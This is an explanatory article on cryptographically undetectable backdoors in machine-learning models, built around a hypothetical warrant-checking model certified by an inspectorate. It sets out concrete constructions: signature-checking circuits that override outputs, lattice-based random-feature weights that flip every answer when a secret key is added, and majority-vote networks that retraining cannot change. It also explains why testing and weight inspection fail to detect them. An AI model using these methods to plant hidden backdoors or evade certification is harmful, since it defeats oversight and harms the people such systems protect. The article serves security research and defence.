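# Undetectable backdoors and the limits of verifying an AI system from its weights

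## What an undetectable backdoor is, and why it limits certification

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who holds a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. On other inputs, the model works as its buyer expects. Researchers have studied backdoors in neural networks since about 2017, for most of that time by experiment. Some published ways to plant backdoors, others published ways to find them, and others then planted backdoors that those methods missed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead defined undetectability formally and proved that a dishonest maker can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that anyone able to detect it could also solve mathematical problems that modern cryptography relies on being hard. For certain simple networks, this holds even if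 the inspector can read the entire model.

The result matters wherever one party trains a model and another has to vouch for it. Many organisations lack the expertise and computing power to train a model, so they buy one. The buyer can test the model and a regulator can demand to see its inner workings, but neither step may be enough to establish that it has no backdoor.

### Weights, classifiers, triggers and keys

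A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron influences the next. Training means running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights until it sorts those examples correctly, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains. A classifier is a model that puts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "approve" and "deny". Someone who has all the weights can run the model on any input and follow every step of the calculation, but the weights have no labels showing what each number is for.

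In a hypothetical case, a country allows its police to detain people only on a judge's warrant. It installs a model that reads every detention order, with its attachments, before anyone acts on it. The model outputs "allow" or "block", and it must block any order that lacks a warrant. A private company trains the model, and a public inspectorate must certify it before it goes into service. The inspectorate receives the complete weights. The company wants certain marked orders to pass without a warrant. A rights-enforcing AI is a model, like this one, with the authority to block or reverse acts that would violate protected rights. A concealed exception is a hidden condition under which such a model fails to apply its certified rule.

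The mark on the order is the trigger, the feature of an input that sets off the backdoor. It could be the last digits of a file number, or the choice between "Street" and "St." in an address. The backdoor key is the secret information that lets its holder turn an ordinary order into a marked one. Any clerk can see the trigger without recognising it, while the company keeps the key. Goldwasser and her co-authors describe a commercial version in which a bank buys a loan classifier and the seller runs an illicit "profile-cleaning" service, telling applicants which low-order digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank approves the loan.

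### The formal definition

The definition starts from an honest training procedure, Train, which takes samples of labelled data and returns a model *h*. A model produced in this way is a clean model. The dishonest maker has a pair of procedures, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the same kind of data and returns a model *g* together with a key *bk*. Activate takes an input *x* and the key and returns an altered input *x′*, which has to meet two conditions:

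- *x′* lies within a fixed small distance of *x*;
- *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*), where +1 and −1 stand for the two categories.

In the detention case, *x* is an order without a warrant, which *g* blocks, and *x′* is the same order with a few characters changed, which *g* allows. The definition requires the backdoor to work only for a stated set of inputs, but the strongest constructions make it work for every input. Every procedure has to be efficient, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with the security parameter *n*. This parameter works like the length of a cryptographic key, so a maker who wants a better-hidden backdoor chooses a larger *n*.

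The definition so far covers any backdoor, including a clumsy one. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for any data, nobody can efficiently distinguish the models that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. The definition doesn't specify how Backdoor achieves this. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists the places where a maker could interfere: the training data, the random numbers used in training, the training algorithm, and the finished model.

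By this definition, if Train yields accurate models then Backdoor must too, since otherwise an accuracy test would separate them. Undetectability is also always relative to a reference distribution, which is the set of clean models with their probabilities. A theorem is more useful if it compares backdoored models with the output of a standard, widely used procedure than with that of a contrived one, because an inspector may already find the contrived procedure's clean models suspicious.

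A backdoor in this sense differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly so that an ordinary classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial examples arise without anyone planting them, and anyone may find and use them, whereas using a backdoor requires its key. A backdoor can also work with a smaller change to the input. For inputs with *d* coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues put the change needed for a naturally occurring adversarial example at about √*d*, and the change needed for their backdoors at about *d* raised to a small power that the maker chooses. With *d* = 10,000 and a power of one quarter, that is roughly 100 against 10, ignoring constants.

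### The distinguishing game

Cryptographers make "nobody can tell" precise by means of a game. A referee tosses a fair coin. On heads the referee runs Train, on tails Backdoor, and then hands over the resulting model without the key. A distinguisher, which is any procedure that examines a model and guesses where it came from, outputs "clean" or "backdoored". Its advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

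advantage = | Pr[output is "backdoored", given a backdoored model] − Pr[output is "backdoored", given a clean model] |

A distinguisher that ignores the model has advantage 0, and one that is always right has advantage 1. An advantage of 0.001 means guessing correctly 50.05 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The standard definition requires every efficient distinguisher to have negligible advantage, meaning that as *n* grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², and the inverse of any other polynomial in *n*. The restriction to efficient distinguishers matters because a distinguisher with unlimited time could try every possible key. Rolling a die often enough reveals whether it is loaded, but cryptographers can build pairs of probability distributions that differ in important ways and that no known efficient method can tell apart.

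Nobody has proved outright that such pairs exist. The theorems rest on hardness assumptions, which are unproved but well-tested beliefs that a given problem has no efficient solution. A very general one is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. A more specific one is that no efficient algorithm, even a quantum one, can approximate the shortest vector in an arbitrary high-dimensional lattice, a regular grid of points. The proofs work by reduction, converting any successful distinguisher into a solver for the hard problem. If the assumption is false, undetectability is no longer guaranteed, and much of the cryptography that depends on the same problem would also be insecure.

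The strength of the definition depends on how much the distinguisher may see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient distinguisher that can only submit inputs and read outputs has more than a negligible advantage. It is white-box undetectable if the same is true when the distinguisher receives the full description of the model, including its weights. In the version that Vaikuntanathan and colleagues teach, the distinguisher also receives the training data. The inspectorate in the detention case holds the weights, so black-box undetectability alone would not be enough to hide a backdoor from it. Goldwasser and her co-authors also define a much weaker notion, for an auditor who learns only averages such as the model's overall error rate.

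Statistical undetectability drops the limit on the inspector's computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) requires the clean and backdoored models, including all their weights, to be close in total variation distance. For two densities ρ₀ and ρ₁, this distance is ½∫|ρ₁ − ρ₀|, which equals the largest advantage any distinguisher could attain. The definition is not strictly stronger than white-box undetectability, because it requires only that the distance shrink towards zero as the models grow, and it may shrink slowly. In the paper's construction, the network's first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, and the distance is about √(*m*/*n*), up to a logarithmic factor. The paper also gives a fast test whose advantage is of that order, which is small when *m* is much smaller than *n* but not negligible in the cryptographic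 sense. The statistical guarantee therefore applies even to inspectors with unlimited computing power, but it can allow a larger advantage than the computational guarantee, which limits efficient inspectors to a negligible one.

### Every input and the average input

An inspectorate could make two different claims about the detention model. One is that it blocks nearly all orders without a warrant. This is an average-case claim, meaning that it concerns the probability of error on an order drawn at random from some distribution. Testing can support such a claim. If the inspectorate draws 10,000 warrantless orders at random from that distribution and the model blocks them all, the inspectorate can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on such orders is below about 3 in 10,000.

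The other claim is that the model blocks every order without a warrant. This is a worst-case claim, so a single counterexample refutes it. Random testing gives it very little support, because the counterexamples may be very rare inputs. An undetectable backdoor's counterexamples must be rare, because if marked orders were common in ordinary data, the model's errors would reveal the backdoor. Suppose an ordinary order carries the mark by accident with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. A billion random test orders would then include a marked one with probability about 2⁻⁹⁸.

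*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) expresses the gap between the two claims as a single condition. The attacker turns a function *f* into a function *f′* that differs from *f* on the chosen trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. Any statement about averages that holds for *f* therefore also holds for *f′*, to within about ε. But the rule about warrants must hold for each person the police might detain, and a backdoored model can violate it for anyone the company selects while scoring as well as the clean model on every sample the inspectorate draws.

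Clean models often fail worst-case claims too. The MIT lecture derives a geometric reason for this from Michel Talagrand's inequality. If inputs consist of *n* independent bits and a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of them, then almost every input is within a constant multiple of √*n* bit-flips of one that the classifier gets wrong. The argument requires independent bits, and the words of a legal document are not independent, but it is still a reason not to assume that a clean model is correct on every input. A backdoor also lets one party cause a failure at will, on the order it wants, with a smaller change.

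### The certification lemma

Testing cannot settle a worst-case claim, and a short lemma shows that examining the weights achieves little when the backdoor is white-box undetectable. A certifier here is any procedure that receives a model and either accepts or rejects it.

A certifier that accepts clean models with probability *p* accepts backdoored models with probability at least *p* − ε, where ε is its advantage at distinguishing the two kinds of model.

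*Proof.* Any certifier gives a distinguisher that outputs "backdoored" exactly when the certifier rejects. If the certifier accepts a clean model with probability *p* and a backdoored model with probability *q*, the distinguisher outputs "backdoored" with probability 1 − *p* and 1 − *q* respectively. Its advantage is the absolute difference, |(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)| = |*p* − *q*|. Since the advantage is at most ε, *q* is at least *p* − ε.

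The lemma holds for any certifier, and undetectability means that ε is tiny. Suppose the inspectorate's certifier accepts clean models with probability 0.99 and has an advantage of 0.001. It then accepts backdoored models with probability at least 0.989. It rejects about 10 of every 1,000 clean submissions and at most about 11 of every 1,000 backdoored ones. If the inspectorate initially put the probability that a submission had a backdoor at 10 per cent, a pass should lower that probability to no less than 9.99 per cent.

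Making the certifier stricter does not help. A certifier with the same advantage that rejected 99 per cent of backdoored models would also reject at least 98.9 per cent of clean ones, leaving the country with almost no certified models. Adding more tests does not help either. Unless the number of tests is astronomically large, a set of efficient tests with a rule for combining their results is itself an efficient certifier, so the same lemma applies to it.

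The argument also applies to certificates of properties other than the absence of backdoors. Suppose Train always produced models that no small change of input could fool, and the inspectorate wanted to certify this robustness. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor for Train would yield a classifier that a small change to any input could fool, but that no efficient algorithm could tell from the robust one. An efficient certifier that passes the robust models must therefore pass the backdoored ones too. The same reasoning applies to any future training method for which an undetectable backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that users of models from an untrusted maker have to assume the risk of a backdoor.

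The lemma does not establish whether a given model has a backdoor or how common dishonest makers are. It also places no meaningful limit on certification when ε is large. The size of ε depends on the kind of model and how its maker trains it, and cryptographers have proved undetectability only for particular model classes and kinds of access.

### Where the lemma stops applying

The lemma's limit on certification applies when the certifier receives only the model, the maker can submit any model that resembles the clean ones, and the certifier must pass or fail the model without modifying it or seeing the inputs it will receive in use. Each of these conditions can be changed.

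Besides the weights, an inspectorate can demand provenance, the evidence of how the company made the model: code, data, random numbers, and a record of who held the weights and when. Two models that look alike may have different histories, so a certifier that checks the history doesn't have to tell them apart by their weights alone. The 2022 paper discusses having the maker prove that it ran the agreed training procedure, but warns that the proof must also cover the random numbers, because the paper's white-box backdoors tamper only with those.

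The state can also restrict which models companies may submit. It could require the warrant check to be a few lines of ordinary code that look up the warrant number in the court's register, and let the neural network handle only tasks where an error does less harm. This would limit what the system can do, since people use neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to write out as short rules. The restriction also helps only if there is a positive argument that the permitted class of models leaves no room to hide a backdoor. It is not enough that nobody has yet constructed an undetectable backdoor for that class. When Quanta Magazine reported on the 2022 results, for example, the white-box proofs covered only networks with a single layer between input and output, and whether they would extend to deep networks was an open question.

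A third possibility is to alter the model, or the way the office runs it, without first deciding whether it contains a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes undetected germs and does no harm if there were none. Their example resembles a concealed exception. A tax office buys a screening model that is 90 per cent accurate but also contains a secret list of favoured people whose returns it always clears. Mitigation of this kind aims to make any such list harmless. The proofs rely on assumptions about the pattern that a task's correct answers follow. It is an open question how many real tasks meet these assumptions, and judging whether a legal document is a valid warrant does not obviously do so.

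Finally, the inspectorate can wait until the orders arrive and judge them one at a time. Christiano and colleagues chose this setting because undetectable backdoors exist when a defender has to flag a whole model without a particular input to examine. Their defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. This defender has more information than the certifier in the lemma, because a marked order carries the mark. That information is enough only if the attacker must have a method that works for a randomly drawn trigger. If attackers can pick the trigger themselves, as the company in the detention case would certainly prefer to do, they can make the clean and backdoored cases look the same to the defender.

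## A backdoor locked by a digital signature

The 2022 paper's most general construction works for any model. The dishonest maker trains a classifier normally, then attaches a small circuit without changing the classifier itself. The circuit checks part of every input for a valid digital signature and overrides the classifier's output only if it finds one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this backdoor is black-box undetectable if one-way functions exist. Adding the circuit does not require the training data, so anyone who handles a finished model on its way to the buyer could do it.

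### Digital signatures

A digital signature shows that a message comes from the holder of a particular secret key. A signature scheme consists of three efficient procedures:

- Gen produces a secret signing key *sk* and a public verification key *vk*.
- Sign takes *sk* and a message and returns a signature, which is a string of bits.
- Verify takes *vk*, a message and a signature, and either accepts or rejects.

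A digital signature depends on the whole message, so copying it onto a different message does not work. This differs from a handwritten signature, which looks much the same on every document, so a forger can copy it from one to another.

Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme with a game. An attacker receives *vk* and can request signatures on any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. It wins if it then produces a message-signature pair that Verify accepts and that it has not already received. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. Anyone with *vk* can then easily check whether a pair is valid, but producing a new valid pair without *sk* is infeasible. The maker of a backdoored model can put *vk* inside the model and keep *sk* private.

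### A simpler version with a checksum

Goldwasser and colleagues first present a version without signatures. The maker divides an input's numbers into *k* groups and draws a secret pattern of *k* random bits. For each group, the circuit counts how many numbers are zero or above and records 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. If all *k* results match the secret pattern, the model outputs the sign of one designated number in the input instead of the classifier's answer.

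With three groups and the pattern 1, 0, 1, an input whose groups contain 2, 4 and 3 such numbers gives 0, 0, 1, which doesn't match. Changing the sign of any one number in the first group (from 5 to −5, say) makes that group's count odd, so the input matches the pattern. Each mismatched group needs one such change, and setting the output may need one more, so *k* + 1 changes are always enough.

Any given input matches a randomly drawn pattern with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a tester who submits *q* inputs hits a trigger with probability at most *q*/2ᵏ. The paper suggests a *k* of about 2,000. The checksum alone therefore hides the backdoor very well from someone who can only query the model.

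Its weakness is that the same pattern serves both to recognise a trigger and to make one. Anyone who reads the network can find the pattern and use it to mark their own inputs. Someone who collects enough marked inputs can work out the pattern without ever seeing the network. In the detention case, a clerk with a few of the company's marked orders might learn to mark his own.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

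The signature version treats each input as three parts, *x* = (*w*, *y*, *σ*). Most of the content is in *w*, the single bit *y* stands for the output the attacker wants, and *σ* is a field as long as a signature. If *h* is the honest classifier, the backdoored model *g* is:

- *g*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)ʸ, if Verify accepts *σ* as a signature on the message (*w*, *y*);
- *g*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*), otherwise.

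The backdoor key is the signing key. To mark an order, the company leaves *w* unchanged, sets *y* to the value for "allow", signs *w* and *y* together, and writes the signature into the field *σ*. If a signature has *s* bits, this changes at most *s* + 1 bits of the input. The input has to be long enough to hold a signature and still look normal, so the construction suits a scanned document much better than a form with ten short fields.

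The signature has to cover *y* as well as *w*. Otherwise, as van Harskamp (2025) explains in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, anyone holding one marked input could change only the bit that selects the output and so create a marked input that the maker never issued.

### Finding a trigger means forging a signature

The proof is a reduction. Suppose some efficient procedure A can read the full description of *g* and find an input on which *g* and *h* differ. The two models can differ only where Verify accepts, so that input must contain a valid signature.

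A forger could then take a verification key from the unforgeability game, train an honest classifier, attach the circuit containing that key, and give the result to A. When A returns an input on which the honest and backdoored models differ, the forger reads the message and signature from that input. The forger never needs the signing key and succeeds exactly as often as A does. Since no efficient forger succeeds with more than negligible probability, neither does A.

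Black-box undetectability follows. A distinguisher gets identical answers from *g* and *h* until it submits an input on which they differ. Its advantage can't exceed its probability of submitting such an input, which is negligible.

The reduction gave A the complete model, including its weights, so someone who reads them may recognise the verification circuit, copy the key, and understand what would set off the backdoor, yet still be unable to produce a trigger. In the checksum version, anyone who understands the circuit can set off the backdoor.

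An inspectorate might search for failures by having experts write misleading orders, or by running a program that uses the weights to steer towards an order that the model wrongly allows. Such searches can find the honest classifier's own mistakes, but no efficient search will find a marked order. An inspectorate that finds no failures has therefore learned almost nothing about whether this kind of backdoor is present. But if it recognises the circuit, it knows without an example that the claim that the model blocks every order without a warrant is false, because the company can sign any order.

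### Why marked inputs do not help to make more

Clerks and police officers handle every marked order, and one of them might also study a pile of these orders to learn how to mark another. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing marked inputs doesn't help someone mark new ones.

Their definition of non-replicability compares an informed attacker with an uninformed one. Both receive the model, but the informed attacker may also request marked versions of any inputs it chooses. Each then tries to produce an input and a slightly altered version of it that the model classifies differently. The informed attacker may not use a marked input it received as the altered version. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient informed attacker, some efficient uninformed attacker succeeds as often, up to a negligible difference. The definition has to be comparative because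 even classifiers without backdoors have adversarial examples, so a definition under which nobody could find any misclassified input might be impossible to satisfy.

To prove that the signature backdoor qualifies, the paper builds the uninformed attacker out of the informed one. The uninformed attacker generates its own key pair, swaps its verification key into the model, and runs the informed attacker on the result. Because it holds the matching signing key, it can supply every marked input that the informed attacker requests. The informed attacker cannot output a new validly signed input, since that would be a forgery, so whatever it finds must be an ordinary adversarial example of the honest classifier, which works just as well on the original model.

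The signature on a marked order is tied to that order's text. If an officer copies it onto an order against someone else, the signature is invalid and the model treats the order as usual. The company can therefore sell favours one order at a time without letting buyers reuse the signatures on other orders. The same property hampers an investigator who intercepts some marked orders and wants to generate thousands more to train a detector.

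### What random testing can rule out

The earlier bound of about 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean tests follows from a general formula. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that a model handles *n* random orders without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

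*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The bound falls only in proportion to the number of tests, while the maker can make triggers rarer exponentially by lengthening the signature.

If the inspectorate ran a trillion tests a second for a century, instead of a billion tests in all, it would run about 3.2 × 10²¹ tests. At the earlier trigger rate of one input in 2¹²⁸, or about one in 3.4 × 10³⁸, the probability that any of them would hit a trigger is about 10⁻¹⁷. If every test came out clean, the inspectorate could put the failure rate below about 10⁻²¹. That is a very low bound for ordinary errors, but it is still some 10¹⁷ times higher than the actual frequency of triggers. Lowering the bound to that frequency would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years at the same speed.

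Valid signatures can be rare and still be forgeable. In an implementation with 1,024-bit signatures from RSA, a widely used scheme, van Harskamp puts the chance that a random input carries a valid signature at 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. That is the chance for a blind guess, but someone who factored the large number in the public key could compute valid signatures directly, and factoring takes far fewer than 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. The arithmetic above shows that random testing fails, while only the hardness assumption rules out cleverer ways of finding a trigger.

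### Tests on image classifiers and a small language model

The 2022 paper contains no experiments. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) applied the construction to image classifiers, hiding the message and signature invisibly in the lowest-order bits of the pixel values. The tests used ResNet-18, a standard image network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the backdoored model classified 92.29 per cent of pictures correctly when they carried no valid signature, against 92.26 per cent for the clean model on unaltered pictures. With a valid signature, accuracy fell to 0.80 per cent. This is below the roughly 10 per cent expected from random guessing because the circuit is built to put a wrong category first. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, accuracy fell from 80.11 to 1.03 per cent.

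These figures match the theorem's prediction, as expected. In practice, the signature has to fit in the input, which limits the choice of signature scheme. A signature from Ed25519, a common scheme, has 512 bits and fits into the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture. One from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, has about 19,000 bits and doesn't fit. The backdoor is also fragile. Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker's picture reaches the model unprocessed, and they report that misplacing the signature by one pixel leaves the backdoor inactive. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that a user can disable such a backdoor by overwriting the part of the input that holds the signature. This works only if the user knows which part that is and the task doesn't need it.

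The backdoor can also increase running time. Extracting and checking a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the picture with ResNet-18. The theorem does not rule out detection by timing, because the formal definition of a black-box distinguisher lets it see only outputs. But timing is not a dependable test. The relative delay shrinks as the classifier grows, and van Harskamp measured no slowdown after adding an RSA circuit to a small language model that scores how similar two sentences are. The backdoored version took 0.46 seconds on a batch of sentences, and the original took 0.49. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change either, since the original model still answers them.

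### Why retraining may not remove it

A buyer who can't find a backdoor may hope to destroy it by training the model further, usually with gradient descent. This method calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the model's error on some data, then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The list of these effects is called the gradient, and a weight whose entry is zero does not move.

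For most natural versions of the signature circuit, the gradient entries for the circuit's weights are already zero. The buyer can't produce valid signatures, so the retraining data contain none and the circuit rejects every example. If the circuit's final unit outputs a flat zero whenever it rejects, tiny changes to the weights feeding into it don't affect the model's error, so retraining changes the classifier but not the circuit.

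Goldwasser and colleagues prove something much more general. They call a network persistent if its gradient is zero, and they show that anyone can convert any network into a persistent one that computes exactly the same function. The new network is larger only by a constant factor and has one extra layer. It consists of three copies of the original side by side, with a final unit that takes a majority vote. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the copies' outputs, each 0 or 1, the final unit outputs 1 when

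*a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 3/2

Changing a single weight inside one copy can change at most that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. A small change to one of the final unit's weights doesn't affect the output either, because the three copies always agree, so their sum is either 0 or 3 and the threshold can lie anywhere between those values. Since no small change to any single weight alters the output, every entry in the gradient is zero, whatever data and measure of error the buyer chooses. Gradient descent therefore leaves the network exactly as it was, however many steps the buyer runs.

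The theorem does not cover methods that alter many weights at once, because each entry in the gradient describes a change to one weight while the others stay fixed. A buyer could add random noise to all three copies, or prune the network by deleting units that never become active on clean data. The buyer could also train a fresh network on the purchased model's answers, and the new network would contain no trace of the circuit. Ngo and colleagues, who also use signature circuits as watermarks to prove ownership of a model, concede that a copy made in this way does not inherit the watermark. A fully persistent network would also look odd, because the buyer would notice that retraining had no effect. A maker who wants to avoid suspicion would do better to use the natural version, in which the classifier still learns.

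Experiments suggest that whether a backdoor survives retraining depends heavily on where it sits in the model. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compared three kinds in a classifier trained on German traffic signs and then retrained on a smaller set of Belgian signs. A backdoor learned from tampered training data faded slowly. One written directly into the weights vanished after a single pass through the new data, while one built into the network's architecture survived. The signature circuit resembles the architectural kind when the maker attaches it as a separate component. But *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes learned backdoors in language models that remained almost fully effective through later training on other tasks. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether white-box undetectable backdoors persist, and *Implementing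 a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), which built one, did not test this.

### The circuit is open to inspection

The construction's main weakness is that it does not try to hide the circuit. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues state that the backdoor is not white-box undetectable, because an inspector with the weights can examine the circuit directly, and van Harskamp says the same of the simple version he built. The certification lemma does not protect the company here, since an inspector who can recognise the circuit has a large advantage. The circuit also contains the verification key, so an inspectorate that found it could run Verify on every archived order and identify those the company had marked.

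Recognising the circuit may take some work. An inspectorate could require a fixed, published architecture, which would rule out a separate program attached to the network. But artificial neurons can carry out any logical operation, so a maker could build the verification procedure out of ordinary layers. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch how to do this in four layers with a signature scheme based on lattice problems. They think the result would look more like a naturally trained network, and that in some cases a maker might be able to hide the circuit from someone reading the weights, but they do not prove this. They also leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. They note that a straightforward use of obfuscation, which rewrites a program to conceal how it works, would not be enough to guarantee both properties.

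## A backdoor hidden in the random numbers used for training

An inspector who reads the weights can find a signature circuit because a clean model contains nothing like it. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction avoids this problem by adding nothing to the model. The dishonest maker uses the agreed architecture and training code and the client's data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. For one kind of network, the resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable if certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers.

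### Learning with random features

Learning with random features takes less computation than most training methods, which adjust all of a network's weights. The maker fills the first layer with random numbers, keeps them fixed, and trains only the final layer. Each first-layer unit turns the input into a single number, called a feature. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the features and outputs its sign. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the method in 2007 as a fast approximation to kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples.

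In the version with random Fourier features, every feature is a cosine. For an input *x* consisting of *d* numbers, a network with *m* features computes

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) ), with *i* running from 1 to *m*.

The inner product ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies each number in the input by the matching number in *g*ᵢ and adds up the results. Each *g*ᵢ is a list of *d* independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each *b*ᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the *w*ᵢ.

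The quantity ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ is the feature's phase. The cosine repeats whenever the phase grows by 1, so only the fractional part matters, and phases of 0.10, 1.10 and 7.10 all give the same value. Adding one half to the phase reverses the feature's sign.

The first-layer weights of a clean model are purely random, so a maker never has to explain any individual value. But the inspector knows exactly which distribution the weights should follow and can test them against it.

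### Random vectors with a secret direction

To exploit this layer, the maker needs vectors that look like ordinary noise but share a secret property. These vectors come from the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem, which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021.

A solver receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a standard normal vector in *n* dimensions and *z* is a number between 0 and 1. In one case, *z* is random and has nothing to do with *y*. In the other,

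*z* = γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* (mod 1),

where *s* is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a stretching factor, *e* is a little normal noise, and "mod 1" means discarding the whole-number part. The solver has to decide which case it faces.

If *z* kept its whole-number part and had no noise, anyone could recover *s* from *n* pairs with school algebra. Discarding the whole-number part removes most of the information, because γ is at least 2√*n*. In 100 dimensions γ is at least 20, so moving *y* by 0.05 or less along the secret direction takes *z* through its full range from 0 to 1.

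Bruna and co-authors proved that an efficient solver for CLWE, even one that works only on random pairs, would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice. A maker who draws a key at random can therefore rely on the difficulty of the hardest lattices. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers is based on the same lattice problems. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* also cites a later, simpler proof that needs the lattice problems to be hard only for classical computers.

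The backdoor uses a variant in which the sampler keeps only vectors *y* whose *z* is close to ½. These vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced parallel sheets at right angles to the secret direction, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Viewed from almost any other direction, the sheets overlap and the vectors look normally distributed. Goldwasser and colleagues adapt a proof by Bruna and colleagues to show that, under the same lattice assumption, no efficient procedure can tell these vectors from normally distributed ones.

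### How the key reverses every feature

The maker first draws a secret vector *bk*, the backdoor key. It then draws each *g*ᵢ from the pancake distribution for that key, so that

⟨*g*ᵢ, *bk*⟩ ≈ *k*ᵢ + ½,

where *k*ᵢ is a whole number that can differ from feature to feature. From then on, the maker behaves honestly. It draws the *b*ᵢ as usual and trains the final layer on the real data. To activate the backdoor, it adds the key to an input: *x′* = *x* + *bk*.

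Adding the key raises each feature's phase *p* by about *k* + ½. The whole number makes no difference, and the half reverses the sign:

cos(2π(*p* + *k* + ½)) = cos(2π*p* + π(2*k* + 1)) = −cos(2π*p*).

A feature with phase 0.10 has the value cos(36°) = 0.81. If its inner product with the key is 3.5, its phase becomes 3.60, which is equivalent to 0.60, and its value becomes cos(216°) = −0.81. Another feature might have phase 0.35 and an inner product of −7.5. Its phase becomes −7.15, equivalent to 0.85, and its value goes from −0.59 to 0.59. Since every feature changes sign, so does their weighted sum. If the model blocked the unmarked order because it scored −0.4, the marked order scores about 0.4, and the model allows it.

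The inner products are only approximately half-integers. If each phase is off by at most δ, the error in the final sum is at most √*m* · δ, up to a constant factor. The maker chooses δ small enough that this error is smaller than the sum. The theorem therefore assumes that valid inputs do not score too close to zero. Inputs that score too close to zero are near the boundary between the two categories, where ordinary methods for finding adversarial examples work anyway.

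The maker can also confine the key to a few coordinates. It picks a whole number *c*, hides the pancake structure in *d*^(1/*c*) randomly chosen coordinates, and fills the rest with ordinary normal draws. The key then has length 2*d*^(1/(2*c*)). With *d* = 10,000 and *c* = 2, it changes 100 coordinates and has length 20. A larger *c* gives a smaller change but less security, because the protection comes from a lattice problem in *d*^(1/*c*) dimensions. With *c* = 4, the problem would have 10 dimensions and be easy to solve.

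In the detention case, the company could add the key to the pixel values of a scanned order. The construction doesn't carry over directly to a model that reads words, because it requires inputs that still make sense after someone adds small numbers to them. Unlike a signature, which lets the company choose the output, the key reverses every answer, so adding it to an order with a valid warrant would make the model block the order.

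### Detecting the backdoor would solve the lattice problem

Suppose a distinguisher can separate backdoored networks from clean ones. Anyone could then use it to test whether a batch of vectors is ordinary noise or comes from the pancake distribution. They would install the vectors as the first layer of a network, train the final layer honestly, and run the distinguisher on the finished model. That model is distributed exactly like a clean one if the vectors are ordinary noise, and exactly like a backdoored one if they come from the pancake distribution. The distinguisher therefore has the same advantage on vectors as on models, so an efficient distinguisher with a non-negligible advantage would break the lattice assumption.

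Everything after the choice of vectors is honest training, so this argument holds even when the inspector has the data, the code and every weight. It also holds for any efficient way of training the final layer. A proof of honest training therefore has to cover the random numbers too.

The result explains why spectral methods, a popular family of detection methods, fail. They look for a direction in which a set of vectors varies unusually, but pancake vectors vary by almost the same amount in every direction, including the secret one. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite results, some older than the link to lattices, showing that algorithms that use only statistical averages need more than polynomial time on closely related problems. These results are evidence for undetectability that doesn't depend on the lattice assumption, though they cover only certain kinds of algorithm.

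An inspector with unlimited time could still find the key by trying every direction until one gave inner products that were all near half-integers, so the backdoor is computationally but not statistically undetectable.

### What the 2026 implementation found

In his 2025 thesis, van Harskamp built this backdoor and the ReLU version described below, and reported no loss of accuracy. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, from September 2026, tested the cosine version in more detail. The team used two standard scientific Python libraries and no cryptographic software, which they took as evidence that planting such a backdoor requires only ordinary programming skills.

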